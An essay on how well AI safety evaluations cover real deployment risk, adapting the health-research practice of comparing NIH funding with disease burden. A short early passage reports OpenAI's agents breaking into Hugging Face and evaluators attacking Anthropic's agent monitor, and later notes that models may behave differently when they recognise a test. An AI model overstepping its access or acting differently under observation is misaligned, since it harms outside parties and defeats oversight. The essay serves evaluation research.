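# Does AI Safety Testing Cover the Risks of Real Deployment? How to Measure the Match

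## What it means for testing to match risk

An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model or system can do or how it behaves, and a safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous or tends to behave badly. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, so that people can compare models. Others use red-teaming, in which people or other programs play the attacker and change tactics as they find weak points. Companies and governments base some of their most consequential release decisions partly on such tests, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts. Nobody can test for every risk, so it matters which ones are tested.

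### Who does the testing, and how much of it there is

Developers test their own models before release and usually publish the results in a "system card". Many also have a written safety framework. Bengio and colleagues found that most of these frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. A minority also cover discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation, and several developers added sections on manipulation or misalignment in 2025.

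Governments run tests too. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Read the Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has evaluated over 30 leading models since its founding in November 2023. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) lists the main areas of testing as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. Independent evaluators such as METR also test models, mostly remotely through a software interface. Regulators have begun to require outside checks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to bring in independent evaluators, and Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to pay for an outside compliance audit every year.

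Finally, academic researchers write benchmarks and test models after release. They do much of the work on social harms such as bias. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) graded the detail of 186 release reports from developers and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders, on a scale from 0 to 3. Third-party evaluations averaged 2.64, and developers' release reports averaged 0.77. Part of that gap comes from the method, since the researchers found the outside studies by searching for tests of these harms. Still, readers will often learn more about how a model treats different groups of people from a university than from the model's developer.

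An evaluation portfolio is the full set of evaluations that a developer, an evaluator or the whole field runs. Its coverage is the set of risks it tests and the effort spent on each. Effort can be measured in money, staff time, papers, benchmarks or individual test items, and the choice of measure can considerably change how the effort appears to be divided among risks.

Outsiders have rarely examined how leading AI developers use AI internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two occasions when they did so from inside the company. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. That summer, METR and Redwood Research had six days on site at OpenAI to investigate how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The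 incident was so large that the investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The chief executives of both companies have since promised to host outside evaluators. But in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports many open questions about the science and the evaluators' independence. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that calls for several evaluation organisations in each company, working "across a range of priority risk areas". Someone will have to choose those areas and decide how many evaluators to assign to each.

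There is little direct evidence that testing for one risk displaces testing for another. Charnock and colleagues say only that on-site assessments "may slow or displace other work" for evaluators and developers. The argument rests mostly on how few people can do the work. Realistic tests are slow and costly, and only a handful of well-resourced organisations can run rigorous outside evaluations, according to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. A specialist who spends a week on a weapons test can't spend that week on anything else. Developers are also in a hurry, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't.

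The people who choose between tests describe the same pressure, and their reasons have little to do with how much harm a failure would cause. In interviews by Reuel and colleagues, someone at a non-profit developer said social-impact tests were missing because of a lack of research staff. Someone at a company said that such tests often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

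### Why a test score is not a risk

Deployment risk is the harm to expect from a system in use. It is the product of three quantities:

deployment risk = exposure × failure rate × severity

Exposure is how often people or systems meet a situation where the failure could occur. The failure rate is how often the system then fails, and severity is how bad the resulting harm is. Safety engineers usually work with two factors, the likelihood of harm and its severity, which is the definition of risk that Ziosi and colleagues take from the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51. Splitting likelihood into exposure and failure rate is useful for AI because a test score can at most stand in for the failure rate, and exposure has to come from another source.

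Suppose a chatbot has two faults. It sometimes invents a reference when a student asks for sources, and it sometimes gives the wrong dose when a patient asks about a drug. In tests, each fault occurs 1% of the time. This figure and those below are made up, but the arithmetic would work the same way with real ones.

| | Invented reference | Wrong drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in tests | 1% | 1% |
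| Exposure (occasions per month) | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures per month | 1,000 | 100 |
| Severity (average loss per failure) | $5 | $50,000 |
| Deployment risk (loss per month) | $5,000 | $5,000,000 |

Invented references and wrong doses look identical on a scorecard. The invented references look ten times worse when we count failures, but the wrong doses are a thousand times worse when we also account for severity.

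Real exposure figures can spread equal-looking scores almost as widely. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, took test results for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and multiplied the share of harmful prompts it did not refuse by how common each kind of request is in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of the test prompts about self-harm and 84.8% of the sexual ones, so the failure rates differ by a factor of about seven. But self-harm made up 0.05% of real queries and sexual content 5.93%. The products come to roughly 1 unrefused self-harm request per 100,000 queries, against about 900 for sexual content. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, but its own inputs multiply out to this one.)

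A bad answer to someone thinking of suicide can lead to a death, while many sexual requests may be for harmless fiction, so the 800-fold difference doesn't establish that sexual content is the larger problem by that factor. The calculation doesn't account for severity, and benchmarks rarely do either. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and just 14 of those included a principled justification for the boundaries between levels.

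The failure rate is also less reliable than it looks. The calculation assumes that a model refuses real requests about as often as it refuses test prompts, and there is reason to doubt this. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tuned models to sound warm and empathetic. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently.

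### Use, harm and testing

People arguing about whether testing matches risk often confuse three distributions. The distribution of use shows how much people use AI for different purposes, such as coding, homework and talking about health. The distribution of harm shows which failures hurt people, how many they hurt and how badly. The distribution of testing shows where evaluators put their effort. Auditing a portfolio means comparing its testing with both use and harm.

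A small share of an AI system's use can cause most of the serious harm. Imagine a chatbot that has a million conversations about spreadsheets and a hundred with people in a mental health crisis. Nearly all of the serious harm might come from those hundred. If the developer chose test cases in proportion to use, the test set would be very realistic but would include almost none of the conversations most likely to hurt someone.

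Evidence about use and evidence about harm also come from different sources. Ziosi and colleagues treat usage data and incident data as separate categories, each with its own gaps. Developers hold most of the usage data and disclose little of it. Public incident databases depend largely on voluntary reports, so they may overrepresent the cases that drew the most attention, which may not be the most likely or the worst.

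Even a perfect list of incidents can't show how risky a system is without a measure of how much the system was used. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with self-driving cars. The US road-safety regulator requires certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes, but a fleet that drives more miles has more chances to crash, so the raw counts mix up how safe the cars are with how far they drive. A study of Waymo's driverless taxis was able to measure crashes against 7.14 million miles of driving because the researchers had access to Waymo's mileage, but Waymo had an interest in the result. The same problem applies to chatbots. A model with ten times the users will probably produce more incidents even if it is just as reliable, and the company that knows the number of users is the company under scrutiny.

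### Two jobs for one set of tests

What counts as a good match also depends on the test's purpose. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes two goals that evaluations usually serve at once. Stress-testing puts a model into rare, severe or hostile situations to see how it responds. Frequency estimation predicts how often failures will occur in ordinary use.

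Prompts that suit stress-testing can be nearly useless for estimating how often a model will misbehave in deployment. OpenAI keeps sets of real prompts that made its earlier models misbehave, and Williams and colleagues tested whether scores on them predicted which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common after a new release. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, scores on these prompts predicted the direction correctly 7 times, about what chance would give. Deployment simulation, in which the unreleased model answers a representative sample of real past conversations, was right 12 times. The difference is large, although 13 cases is a small sample.

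Ordinary conversations have the opposite weakness, because very rare failures are unlikely to show up in a sample of them. The OpenAI team analysed about 1.3 million conversations. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have roughly a one-in-eight chance of appearing in a sample that size, but a service with a billion conversations a week would produce about a hundred such failures every week. Some failures are unacceptable even once, such as giving someone real help with a biological weapon.

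A test portfolio can be good for finding the worst cases but bad for measuring how often everyday harms occur, or the reverse. A developer that spends its whole testing budget on weapons and hacking may know its worst cases well but not know how often its chatbot gives bad medical advice. A developer that only samples everyday chats would know that rate, but might not discover a dangerous capability until somebody used it. *RADE* (2026), a paper on when automated systems should pass a case to a stronger model or a person, recommends drawing test cases from real use, then adding hostile, unfamiliar and high-severity ones. That seems right, though somebody still has to decide how much of each to include.

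### Proportional to what?

Making testing effort proportional to observed harm is a natural place to start. If one kind of failure causes a third of the known harm but receives a fiftieth of the testing effort, someone should be able to explain why.

Observed harm includes only what has already happened, so it leaves out a future catastrophe, however likely. Harm may also be low in some area because developers tested for it and fixed what they found, in which case the low figure is a poor reason to stop testing. And a harm can be large but already so well understood that nobody would learn anything from another benchmark, and the money would be better spent on a fix.

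Testing could instead follow expected harm, including harm nobody has seen yet, but estimates of expected harm depend on forecasts, and forecasters disagree. It could also follow the harm that further testing could help prevent. This is probably closest to what a developer with a fixed budget needs to know, but it is the hardest of these options to measure. The best choice may also depend on the test's purpose. Tests that estimate how often problems occur should resemble real use almost by definition, while the case for following past harm is much weaker for stress tests.

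Health researchers have worked on a version of this problem since the 1990s, when they began comparing what funders spend on each disease with its burden, the total harm it causes. To do this, they have to sort money and harm into the same categories and choose a unit that puts an early death and a long illness on one scale. They also have to decide whether funding should be proportional to burden, since some diseases are much easier to study than others. The same decisions arise with AI testing, where there is no agreed unit of harm and no standard set of accounts for what testing costs.

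## How health researchers compare funding with disease burden

Health researchers usually measure burden in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. The World Health Organization, in *The Global Health Observatory*, defines one DALY as the loss of the equivalent of one year of full health. A disease's total has two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + years of healthy life lost to disability

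For early death, researchers count how many more years the person could have expected to live. For disability, they multiply the years someone lives with a condition by a disability weight, a number between 0 (no burden) and 1 (equivalent to death). *The impact of a healthy lifestyle on Disability-Adjusted Life Years*, a Dutch study, gives the example of someone who lives with diabetes for 5 years, at a weight of 0.20, and dies 30 years before their life expectancy. They lose 5 × 0.20 = 1 year of healthy life to diabetes and 30 years to early death, for a total of 31 DALYs.

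The sum for a whole country works the same way. In a made-up example, 20,000 people live for a year with a condition that has a weight of 0.05, and 100 people die of it, on average 30 years early. The disability comes to 20,000 × 0.05 = 1,000 years and the deaths to 100 × 30 = 3,000 years, so the condition causes 4,000 DALYs that year.

Researchers get the weights by asking people to judge how bad different conditions are. The Dutch weights came from panels of medical experts, while other surveys ask the public. In *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, a survey of 37,318 people, the weights ran from 0.004 for mild anaemia to 0.707 for an untreated spinal cord injury at the neck. Weights for the same condition can differ between surveys. The Japanese weight for a moderate bout of infectious disease was about eight times the one in the Global Burden of Disease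 study, which supplies most of the burden figures below. The latest edition of that study, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, uses more than 310,000 data sources.

Counting disability as well as deaths can greatly change how diseases rank. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) used figures for North America in which depression accounted for 4.56 million DALYs in 2004 and injuries for 4.48 million. The same figures attribute about 182,000 deaths that year to injuries and only about 1,000 to depression, so ranking diseases by deaths alone would put depression near the bottom.

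### From two lists to a fitted line

Many of the comparisons concern the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. In the mid-1990s, Congress and the public raised concerns that NIH spending didn't reflect which diseases did the most harm. At Congress's request, the Institute of Medicine investigated, and in 1998 it recommended better tracking of spending by disease and more attention to burden. NIH does consider burden when it sets priorities, according to the National Academies' *Aligning Investments in Therapeutic Development with Therapeutic Need* (2025), but this doesn't show how closely its spending matches burden.

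In 1999 Cary Gross, Gerard Anderson and Neil Powe published a comparison of funding with disease burden in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that set the pattern for later ones. The method begins with a list of diseases, and theirs had 29. All three also worked on *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021), which used 46 diseases that accounted for 68% of the US disease burden and 60% of NIH spending in 2019.

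Next, researchers match the funder's categories to the burden categories, which is often the messiest part. In 2006 and earlier, NIH's institutes could credit the same trial to several diseases. Basic science takes up about 55% of NIH spending, and much of it doesn't belong to any one disease. Nimgaonkar, Mughal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding*, excluded any category that was broad in one source and narrow in the other, along with some with missing years, which left 38 matched categories. They also had to join two versions of NIH's Alzheimer's category, because NIH had changed it partway through the period they studied.

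Researchers can then convert both columns to percentages, so that each disease has a share of the money and a share of the DALYs. Ballreich and colleagues did this for burden because the US population grew between the years they compared, and a disease could otherwise seem to be getting worse only because there were more people to have it.

The amounts also vary enormously. In 2006 NIH spent $2,902 million on AIDS and $17 million on otitis media, a kind of ear infection. On an ordinary scale, AIDS could pull the whole line towards itself. Researchers therefore take logarithms of both funding and burden, which turns equal multiples into equal distances, and fit a straight line:

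log(funding) = a + b × log(burden)

The slope *b* is an elasticity. If it equals 1, a disease with twice the burden typically gets twice the money. Ballreich and colleagues estimated 0.546 for 2019, so a doubling of burden goes with about 46% more funding (2 to the power 0.546 is roughly 1.46). A disease with ten times the burden gets about 3.5 times the money, or about a third as much per DALY. Within a single year, the slope is the same whether the researcher uses dollars or shares, because dividing every figure by the same total only moves the line up or down.

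Finally, researchers look at the residuals, the gaps between the funding each disease received and the funding the line predicts. Gillum and colleagues converted these gaps back into dollars. Subtracting a disease's gap from its actual funding gives its predicted funding.

| Condition, 2006 | Actual funding | Expected from burden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | $2,902 million | $428 million | +$2,474 million |
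| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | $67 million | $680 million | −$613 million |
| Depression | $335 million | $1,054 million | −$719 million |

Depression has the largest shortfall in dollars, but chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease often caused by smoking, has a larger shortfall relative to its expected funding. COPD received about a tenth of the expected amount, while depression received about a third.

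Papers in this field call a disease above the line "overfunded" and one below it "underfunded", which are stronger words than the method justifies. The line describes what NIH typically spends on a disease with a given burden, so a residual measures how far a disease's funding is from typical. A funder could have every disease exactly on the line and still spend too much or too little on all of them. The result can also depend on which line the researcher uses. Under the ordinary line, dementia got $18 million more than expected in 2006. Gillum and colleagues also fitted a model that forced funding to be proportional to DALYs, after adjusting for hospital stays and charges. Under that model, dementia got $524 million less than expected.

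### How much of the funding burden explains

Gross and his co-authors compared NIH funding in 1996 with several measures of disease burden. Funding had no clear relation to the number of new or existing cases and only a weak relation to the number of deaths. DALYs predicted funding best, accounting for 39% of the variation between diseases (R² = 0.39). AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia received more than their DALYs predicted, while COPD, perinatal conditions and peptic ulcers received less.

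Gillum and colleagues repeated the study for 2006, using the same 29 conditions and burden data from 2004. DALYs now explained 33% of the variance in funding. The drop is small for a sample of 29 diseases and may not mean much, but there was no sign that funding had moved closer to burden since the Institute of Medicine's advice. The researchers also checked whether NIH might be aiming at something other than current US burden, but worldwide burden and projections for 2015 and 2030 fitted no better.

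They also tried measures of public interest, including newspaper coverage, television news and the income of charities for each disease. Once they had accounted for DALYs, only charity income still helped predict funding, and DALYs and charity income together explained 41% of the variance. Charities may lobby for their disease, and they may also pay for the early research and training that lets scientists apply to NIH later. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

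The figures around a third come from logarithmic models. Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations*, tested linear relationships across 27 conditions and found far weaker ones, with R² values below 0.03. Even in the logarithmic models, the number of DALYs each disease causes does not explain roughly two-thirds of the variation in funding between diseases.

### Last decade's budget predicts this one

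Ballreich and colleagues found that funding in 2008 explained 88% of the variance in 2019 funding, while disease burden in 2019 explained 29%. When they combined past funding, burden in both years and health spending in one model, it explained 89%, and only past funding remained statistically significant. They got a similar result over 23 years, using the diseases from the 1999 study and funding from 1996.

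This alone needn't be a problem, because a funder that followed burden perfectly would also have a stable budget if the burden of each disease stayed the same. A better test is whether funding changed when burden did. Across the 46 diseases, the correlation between the change in burden and the change in funding from 2008 to 2019 was 0.08, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

The relationship between changes in burden and changes in funding varied by disease. Drug use disorders grew 58%, from 3.5% to 5.5% of the US burden, and their funding rose 25% after inflation. Diabetes' share of the burden rose somewhat, but its funding fell 21%. The share from Alzheimer's and other dementias rose 4%, while their funding rose 352%, from $530 million to $2,398 million.

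Dementia shows that NIH can change its priorities a great deal, but on the whole it didn't do so for the diseases that were growing fastest.

The combined model's coefficients for burden in 2019 and 2008 are nearly equal and opposite (0.554 and −0.539), so in effect it estimates how funding responds to a change in burden. That estimate is very imprecise, though. Its standard error of 0.447 gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.35 to 1.46, which includes both no response and a fully proportional one. The study is therefore strong evidence that budgets persist, but weaker evidence that changes in burden have no influence, a claim better supported by the correlation of 0.08.

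Budgets persist like this partly for administrative reasons. Grants run for years, and Gillum and colleagues note that NIH couldn't redirect money it had already committed in 1998 until the projects ended, sometimes five or more years later. Congress also decides how much each institute gets. But eleven years is longer than most grants, so there must be other reasons. Ballreich and colleagues think the most important one may be the scientists themselves. Those who have spent their careers on one disease can't easily apply their skills to another, and they have good reason to argue for keeping its budget.

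NIH's defenders often say that money should go to the most promising science, whatever the disease burden. Ballreich and colleagues accept that scientific promise matters but doubt that it explains the funding pattern. For that to be true, the same diseases would have had to stay the most promising, in about the same order, for over a decade. I doubt this fully explains the pattern either, though some inertia is probably sensible because experienced teams and existing labs make further work on a disease more productive.

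Inertia also appears outside the United States. *Global distribution of research efforts* (Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to help sort 8.6 million research papers by disease, then compared each disease's share of papers with its share of global DALYs. By its measure, the mismatch fell by about half from 1999 to 2019. It looks as if researchers had responded to the world's needs.

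To check, they recalculated the mismatch with research frozen at its 1999 shares, and the mismatch fell almost exactly as much. When they froze the burden and let research vary, it didn't fall at all. The improvement had come from changes in the burden, mainly a decline in infectious diseases that researchers had studied too little. COVID-19 was an exception, with respiratory infections and tuberculosis rising from 3% of disease-specific papers in 2019 to between 12% and 14% in the next two years.

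### Two ratios, worked out

A fitted line needs a fair number of diseases. For a single one, there is a simpler measure, the effort-to-burden ratio, which is the disease's share of effort divided by its share of burden. A ratio of 1 means that effort is proportional to burden. The figures from Ballreich and colleagues for 2019 give these results, out of a total NIH budget of $39,420 million and a US burden of 111 million DALYs:

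| | HIV/AIDS | COPD |
|---|---|---|
| NIH funding | $3,037 million | $112 million |
| Share of NIH funding | 7.7% | 0.3% |
| DALYs | 415,326 | 5,021,538 |
| Share of US DALYs | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| Effort-to-burden ratio | about 20 | about 0.06 |

NIH spent about $7,300 per DALY on HIV/AIDS and $22 per DALY on COPD, more than 300 times as much for HIV/AIDS. The totals include administration and research not tied to any disease, but counting just the 46 diseases changes the ratios only slightly, to about 23 for HIV/AIDS and 0.07 for COPD.

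The same calculation for 2008 gives about 16 for HIV/AIDS. NIH then cut its funding for the disease by 19% after inflation, but the ratio rose because the disease's share of the burden fell by 40%. A rising ratio can easily look like growing favouritism when funding is just falling more slowly than the burden.

Funders may have reasons for both extremes. AIDS can spread, and it does much more damage in poorer countries than in the US, although Gillum and colleagues found that it remained far above the line when they used worldwide burden. For COPD, a funder might reasonably think that people already know the most useful thing to do, which is to prevent smoking. A ratio can show where someone ought to give a reason, but not whether that reason is good enough.

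Park, Woolhiser and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Over- and Underfunded Diseases by Comparing National Institutes of Health Funding*, applied the ratio to 15 skin conditions. They compiled their own funding figures from the grant database. Two people read each grant's title and abstract, and a third settled disagreements. Melanoma caused 9.75% of the skin burden and received 38.19% of the money, for a ratio of 3.92. Psoriasis caused 12.1% of the burden and received 0.09% of the money, for a ratio below 0.01. But the ratio counts only National Institutes of Health funding. Drug companies have invested heavily in psoriasis and developed new treatments, so patients may be much better served than the ratio suggests.

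### Counting trials and papers

The method also works with measures of effort other than money. In *State of the evidence* (2021), Marshall, L'Esperance and colleagues counted randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign people to treatments by chance. One advantage is that researchers publish trials on nearly every condition, whereas Gross and his co-authors had no funding data for conditions that made up 38% of the total burden.

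The team trained software to find reports of trials among 31 million records in PubMed, an index of medical papers, and to sort them into 22 broad disease categories. The software found an estimated 463,000 reports published between 1990 and July 2020. The team checked samples by hand to estimate how often the software was wrong. The rest of the method was much the same as for funding, except that the team compared trials with global disease burden year by year.

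The slope was 0.52, close to the NIH figure, meaning that 10% more DALYs went with about 5% more trials. But burden explained only 13% of the variance in the number of trials. Trials take time to organise and publish, and when the team allowed for a delay of up to three years, burden explained 29%.

Researchers published about 400 trials on transport injuries from 1990 to 2017, while the model predicted more than 8,000. Enteric (gut) infections had 9,700 fewer trials than predicted, and respiratory infections and tuberculosis had 7,000 fewer. Mental disorders had 38,000 more than predicted. Conditions that mostly affect poorer countries tended to have fewer trials than predicted. Researchers in the most developed fifth of countries ran 82% of the trials.

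The ranking is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. The study's surpluses add up to about 200,000 trials and its shortfalls to only 44,000, although the two should roughly cancel. The use of logarithms probably explains the gap. A model fitted to logs tends to predict too little when researchers convert its results back into counts, unless they correct for this, as Gillum and colleagues did. Many categories may therefore look more over-studied than they are.

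Counting trials also gives a trial of 50 people the same weight as a trial of 10,000. The median trial had 72 participants, and Marshall and colleagues suspect that most were too small to give a definite answer. Counting benchmarks would have the same problem, since one may have a hundred questions and another ten thousand.

Depression received far less NIH money than its disease burden would predict, while mental disorders as a group have the largest surplus of trials worldwide. These results are compatible because the first covers only one condition and one American funder. But reading only one of them could give someone a strong and misleading view of whether mental health gets enough attention.

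The calculation can also be simple. *A comparison between health research output and burden of disease* (Albarqouni, Elessi and Abu-Rmeileh, 2018) collected 511 papers by researchers at Palestinian institutions and multiplied that total by each disease's share of the burden. Cardiovascular disease caused 39.3% of deaths, so the expected number of papers about it was 0.393 × 511 = 201. The actual number was 52. In the same data, cardiovascular disease caused about 15% of DALYs, which would lower the expected number to about 77. The disease appears under-studied by either measure, but using DALYs instead of deaths reduces the shortfall from 149 papers to about 25.

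### Does burden fall where the money goes?

Matching money to burden makes most sense if the money reduces the burden. Nimgaonkar and colleagues tested whether it does for their 38 categories. They compared the total NIH spent on each category from 2006 to 2017 with the percentage change in age-adjusted DALYs over the same years.

They found no significant relationship between spending and change in burden. If the two were unrelated, chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about 65% of the time (p = 0.65). Relative to their funding, HIV/AIDS, Hodgkin's disease and tuberculosis improved more than expected, while drug abuse, suicide and liver cancer did worse than expected.

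They also found that the diseases with the most funding in 2007 tended to have the highest burden in 2017. In their abstract, they infer from this that the research was beneficial, which doesn't follow. Diseases with a heavy burden in 2007 would have attracted more funding then, and most of them still had a heavy burden ten years later.

The results also don't show that the research was useless. The researchers point out that eleven years may be too short for a discovery to reach patients, and that the delay probably differs between diseases. Their analysis leaves out drug companies and other funders. Burden also changes for reasons that have little to do with research, such as the spread of fentanyl, a powerful opioid. Funders may also send money to a problem because it is getting worse, which would hide the benefit of the research in this comparison.

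For HIV/AIDS, the evidence goes beyond a correlation. A large US research effort in the 1980s and 1990s led to effective antiretroviral drugs, and annual deaths fell from about 45,000 in 1995 to 7,000 in 2013. Nimgaonkar and colleagues attribute much of the fall in burden to those drugs. The disease's ratio of about 20 is therefore high partly because the research helped reduce the burden.

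## Where the health comparisons go wrong

Past success is one of several things that can make a comparison of funding with burden misleading, even when every figure is correct. Some of these problems are statistical, and the rest come from what a burden figure leaves out. A comparison of AI testing with harm would have most of the same problems.

### One budget, two verdicts

Carter and Gevorkian compared NIH funding with five measures of disease burden: new cases, existing cases, deaths, years of life lost and DALYs. For 2019, with HIV/AIDS left out, no measure explained more than about 5% of the variation in funding (R² ranged from 0.008 to 0.051). Ballreich and colleagues got 29% for the same funder and year.

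The two teams used different scales and different lists of diseases, and only one of them left out HIV/AIDS. The choice of scale can make an enormous difference. Gillum and colleagues printed the funding and burden of all 29 of their conditions, so anyone can fit both kinds of line to the same data:

| R² for DALYs and 2006 funding | Ordinary scale | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 conditions | 0.006 | 0.35 |
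| Without AIDS | 0.08 | 0.40 |

(The 33% that Gillum and colleagues reported is the 0.35 after a standard correction for the small number of diseases.)

On the ordinary scale, AIDS causes much of the poor fit. It received seven times the average funding, and because R² depends on squared distances from the average, AIDS accounts for about 77% of the variation in funding between the 29 conditions. Its burden was below average, so a line based on DALYs can't explain its high funding.

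Taking logarithms shrinks the gap between AIDS and the other diseases, but it also gives more weight to the diseases with the smallest burdens. Peptic ulcers and otitis media each caused about 40,000 DALYs or fewer and received $17 million. On a logarithmic scale, they help produce a clear upward slope. The fit therefore improves partly because minor diseases get little money, which hardly anyone disputed. Among the nine conditions that each caused more than a million DALYs, funding didn't rise with burden. Depression, injuries and ischaemic heart disease had the largest burdens and received between $335 million and $398 million each, while diabetes, with about a third of depression's burden, received $1,038 million.

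The list of diseases matters as well. Ballreich and colleagues also report a simple correlation of 0.34 for 2019, apparently without logarithms, or an R² of about 0.12. This is still more than twice Carter and Gevorkian's highest figure, even with HIV/AIDS included, so the longer list probably explains much of the remaining difference. The year matters too, since R² for DALYs ranged from 0.05 to 0.23 over the 13 years that Carter and Gevorkian examined. It fell after 2016, when Congress greatly increased spending on Alzheimer's disease but the disease's share of the burden stayed the same.

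Carter and Gevorkian conclude that the relationships between funding and burden are "mostly nonexistent", which seems too strong. In a logarithmic model, a disease with twice the burden does tend to get more money, but in an ordinary linear model, burden accounts for very little of where the dollars went. A good study would report both results and would also refit the line with each disease left out in turn. Carter and Gevorkian did this refitting and found that only removing HIV/AIDS changed their results dramatically. In AI testing, one risk with hundreds of benchmarks could distort a comparison in the same way.

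Changing the measure of burden can also reverse a ranking. In the figures that Gillum and colleagues used, dental and oral disorders accounted for about 110 million new cases in a year, more than the total for all other conditions with data, but ranked only 18th in DALYs. A count of AI incidents likewise ignores severity if a rude reply and a death each count as one.

### The judgements inside a DALY

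DALYs avoid that problem by weighting each condition for severity, but somebody has to choose the weights. Early deaths contributed only about 3,000 years to depression's total in the same data, so nearly all of its burden depends on a judgement about how bad depression is to live with. If every disability weight were half as large, depression would fall from first place to third, behind injuries and heart disease. An error of that size is plausible, because surveys can disagree eightfold about the weight for a moderate infection.

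Early versions of the DALY contained two further judgements. Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez, who led the first Global Burden of Disease study in the 1990s, discounted future years of life by 3% a year. At that rate, 30 lost years count as about 20, and 80 count as about 30. They also used age weights, which made a year of life in young adulthood count for more than a year in infancy or old age. One argument for this was that children and older people depend on adults of working age. Critics objected that a year of life should count equally at any age, and the 2010 edition of the study dropped both adjustments.

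These choices can affect which diseases look underfunded. The burden figures in Gillum's study come from a 2004 update that still used both. In those figures, 17,000 perinatal deaths (deaths around birth) account for 578,000 years of life lost, or 34 years per baby, although a newborn could expect to live for nearly 80. Counting 80 years for each death would raise the total burden of perinatal conditions from about 0.8 million DALYs to 1.6 million.

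Adding up small losses across many people also requires a judgement. Wang (2026), in *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research*, criticises the idea that research money should be proportional to the suffering each disease causes. Back and neck pain made up 3.37% of global DALYs in 2019, while malaria and tuberculosis together made up 3.8%, so proportional funding would give the two pairs nearly the same amount. Many people would rather put more into malaria and tuberculosis, because each patient stands to lose much more. The bioethicist Joseph Millum proposes giving extra weight to the worst off, but there is no agreement on how much.

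Researchers can't remove these judgements, but they can check whether a result depends on them. If depression's burden were half as large and the fitted line stayed where it was, depression's 2006 shortfall would shrink from $719 million to about $430 million. The surplus for perinatal conditions is less secure, since it would drop from $297 million to about $115 million with the larger burden. A full check would recalculate every disease and fit a new line, but even this rough one suggests that the finding of a shortfall for depression is fairly robust. Anyone who builds a severity scale for AI failures will have to make similar judgements, such as how many cases of fraud are as bad as one suicide.

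### What the tables leave out

A disease with no burden estimate has no effort-to-burden ratio, so it can't appear underfunded. According to *The mismatch between the health research and development (R&D) that is needed* (Viergever, 2013), funders spent $6 million in 2011 on Buruli ulcer, a bacterial infection that destroys skin, but there was no global DALY figure to compare this with. *Poverty-related and neglected diseases* (von Philipsborn, Steinbeis and colleagues, 2015) started with 30 neglected diseases and had to drop four because the Global Burden of Disease study didn't include them. The other 26 caused 13.8% of the global disease burden and received 1.34% of global health research spending, a ratio of about 0.1.

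A very small burden figure can mislead in the opposite direction. In Viergever's table, leprosy received about $1,400 per DALY and HIV about $14. Leprosy got only $8 million, but its estimated burden was 6,000 DALYs, so the high ratio is not good evidence that leprosy researchers had too much money.

A table should at least show missing data differently from a zero. An AI audit should therefore keep a visible row for failures that nobody has counted, instead of treating them as harmless.

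The best-known claim about neglected diseases is the "10/90 gap". It comes from a 1990 finding that less than 10% of global health research spending went to the health problems of developing countries, which had more than 90% of the world's preventable mortality. People often restate this as 10% of the money going to diseases that cause 90% of the burden. That is a different claim, because heart disease is common in poor countries too, and research on it in Boston may help patients in Nairobi. The figures are also old, and global health research spending rose from $30 billion in 1986 to $240 billion in 2010.

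The slogan's numbers are out of date, but the imbalance remains. Yegros-Yegros, van de Klippe and colleagues (2020) found in *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* that high-income countries carry about 10% of the global disease burden and produce close to 80% of the research papers. That comparison shows where researchers work but not what they study. Researchers in high-income countries also wrote 58% of the papers on diseases found almost only in poorer countries, although such papers made up just 3% of their output.

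A better test of neglect is to compare the diseases themselves. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues sorted 134 of them by how unequally they affect rich and poor countries:

| | Share of global DALYs | Share of papers | Effort-to-burden ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier burden in rich countries (such as colon cancer) | 13% | 34% | about 2.6 |
| Almost only in poorer countries (such as malaria) | 14% | 4% | about 0.3 |

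The two groups cause about the same burden, but the first gets roughly nine times as many papers.

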